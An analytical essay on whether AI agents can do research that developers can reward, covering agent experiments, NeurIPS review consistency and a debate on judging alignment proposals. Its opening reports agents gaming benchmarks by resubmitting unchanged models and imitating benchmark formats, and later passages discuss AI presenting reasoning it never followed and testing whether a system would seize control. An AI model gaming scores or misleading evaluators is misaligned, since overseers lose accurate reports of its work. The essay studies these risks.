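The agents sometimes tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the 39 was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported, but they relied on another copy of Claude to detect the cheating.

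All of this could be checked because other researchers had already turned words like "deception" into benchmarks, much as Wei describes. The benchmarks measure whether a model lies less in the situations they cover, which is a proxy for honesty. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make every score slow and expensive to obtain.

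In a smaller experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early Opus's Petri score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising that score, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmark.

### Two papers the experts rejected

Much research involves deciding what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results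 as they would a conference submission.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

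Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work. He also recognised the alarm it recommended instead as essentially a method from earlier papers. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look stronger than it was.

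An outsider would probably have caught most of these problems. During the project, the agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper and a review form. It criticized the hand-picked traits, the word lists and the general conclusion drawn from only a few failed signals, and it never recommended acceptance. However, one external AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. An outsider who didn't know the earlier papers might also have missed how little of the alarm was new.

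The original authors may also have been harsher than an outsider, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of his paper, which another reviewer would not have held against it. But the faults they listed were serious enough that any such bias probably didn't change the verdicts.

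The study can't show whether an outsider would recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer could have been judging them well or rejecting everything. A reviewer that rejects everything would give a model nothing to learn from. Having it review the original human papers as well would have been an obvious comparison.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The core team was also already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

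A check that rewarded reproducible findings would have been a poor substitute for the experts' judgement, because both papers would probably have passed it. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments.

### When two committees read the same papers

Most research never gets a reviewer who has spent months on the same question. NeurIPS has twice measured how reliable ordinary reviewing is by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) is a reanalysis of the first experiment by its organisers, seven years later. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

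| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its reviews.

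These figures give a rough false acceptance rate. Suppose that 22.7% of the 2021 submissions deserved acceptance, which is the average share that the committees accepted, and that the committees made independent mistakes. Each committee would then have accepted about 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others. A 9% false acceptance rate is tolerable when nearly a quarter of submissions are good. But if one in a hundred of an AI system's papers deserved acceptance, only about 7% of the papers accepted would deserve it.

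A few acceptances are therefore weak evidence that an AI system does good research. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could report the acceptances without the rejections.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one picked out 29 of the shared papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, with three in common. Cortes and Lawrence found something similar in the 2014 submissions. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers, but not significantly among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are only a proxy for quality, but a model trained on such reviews would plausibly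 learn to avoid obvious faults without learning to do outstanding work.

### Proposals that look right

Reviewers who doubt an experimental result can ask for another experiment, but they can't do that for conceptual alignment research, which includes strategies for controlling systems that don't exist yet and arguments about how those systems might go wrong. Leike hoped that AI would do much of alignment research while people judged it. In an online discussion of that plan, Christiano and Wentworth argued about whether people could judge proposals they couldn't have devised.

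Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, but only some of those would be good. He argued that in such a large space, each extra requirement cuts the number of documents exponentially, so almost all the persuasive proposals would be flawed. Another participant illustrated a similar argument with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ documents are persuasive and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a persuasive document picked at random has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of being correct, and choosing the most persuasive ones doesn't improve the odds.

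Christiano answered that the same argument would count against nearly all persuasive work by humans. It also implies that an evaluator's skill makes no difference until it is almost perfect, which he thought obviously wrong. He thought that how well people can evaluate alignment arguments determines whether it is easier for them to hand the work to machines than to do it themselves. He accepted that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but thought that good work quickly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and the critics are well informed.

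Wentworth replied that human authors are different because they can examine and trust the reasoning that led to their proposals, as well as the finished document, while an AI might present a convincing line of reasoning that it never followed. He agreed that their real disagreement was about how much the evaluator's skill matters.

The counting argument proves too much, because no researcher picks persuasive documents at random. But training on approval removes one reason for an author to do better than random choice, since a persuasive document earns the same reward whether or not it is correct. Christiano is right that the outcome depends on how good the evaluators are, but nobody has measured how well they judge alignment proposals. Measuring that would require a collection of proposals already known to be sound or unsound.

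Leike doubted that people could reliably reject every bad proposal on their own, and expected them to need AI help in finding flaws. He was less concerned about them rejecting some good proposals.

In the same discussion, Christiano thought that recognising a good cipher was clearly easier than inventing one. Another participant pointed out that before anyone could judge AES, a widely used cipher, people had to discover which kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much work as discovering those attacks. Even now, nobody has proved AES secure. Both points can be true, since a check may be easy to apply once people have spent decades working out what to check for. Alignment researchers are at a much earlier stage of that work.

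*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how evaluation could fail even if no AI system tried to sabotage the research. Automated researchers would produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems noticed. Developers would then be confident that their next system was safe when it wasn't.

### Ideas that experiments can test later

An idea that is hard to think of may still be easy to test once someone proposes it. Wentworth gave an example in a later exchange with Carlsmith. He had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after nerve cells release them, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce the disagreement. Wentworth thought the shorter figure was actually the time the chemicals took to drift out of the gap between cells.

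He meant this to show that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. Carlsmith agreed, but replied that if an AI system offered this explanation, people could plausibly check it with an experiment. That is a good answer for ideas the system offers, but Wentworth pointed out that it doesn't help with ideas the system leaves out, because a reader can't confirm that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith also suggests experiments to improve the judging. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test whether AI help enables those people to spot them. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce those results. These experiments would be worth running because they could measure the false acceptance rate, instead of leaving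 it to general argument. The measured rate might still understate the rate in real work, since the mistakes people know how to plant may be easier to find than the ones an AI system makes.

Some of the most important claims are about situations that nobody can safely create. For example, a developer can't safely test whether a powerful system would refuse a real chance to seize control, because the test would require giving it that chance. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". In a discussion of his work, Carlsmith restates a related objection, that developers can't train against an AI takeover by penalising one when it happens.

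Developers can stage a false opportunity instead, or test a weaker system. Both tests are proxies, because a capable system might recognise the staging and a stronger system might behave differently from the weaker one. Carlsmith points out that mistakes are also more serious here than in most research. A developer can try again if a flawed idea ruins a training run, but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe.

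### What a developer could reward today

Today, only research with a trusted measure of success could supply a superhuman training signal for a whole project. At half an hour of GPU time each, 64,000 attempts like those by Chen's agents would take 32,000 GPU-hours, plus scoring, which a large developer can afford. The reward would favour methods that scored higher on the benchmarks than any a researcher had proposed. But 64,000 attempts would also be much more likely to find weaknesses in the benchmarks than the original 150 were.

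In ordinary empirical research, developers could reward some of the steps. For example, a model could predict an experiment's result before running it, and developers could score the prediction like any other forecast. Many machine-learning experiments finish within hours, so the scores would come quickly, and they could reward predictions better than any expert's. They wouldn't show whether the experiment was worth running, which is where Kirgis's agents did badly. Having experts judge whole papers would be as impractical as having them judge mathematical proofs.

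For conceptual research, developers can base rewards only on the opinions of human or AI judges, and nobody knows how often those judges accept a persuasive but wrong answer.
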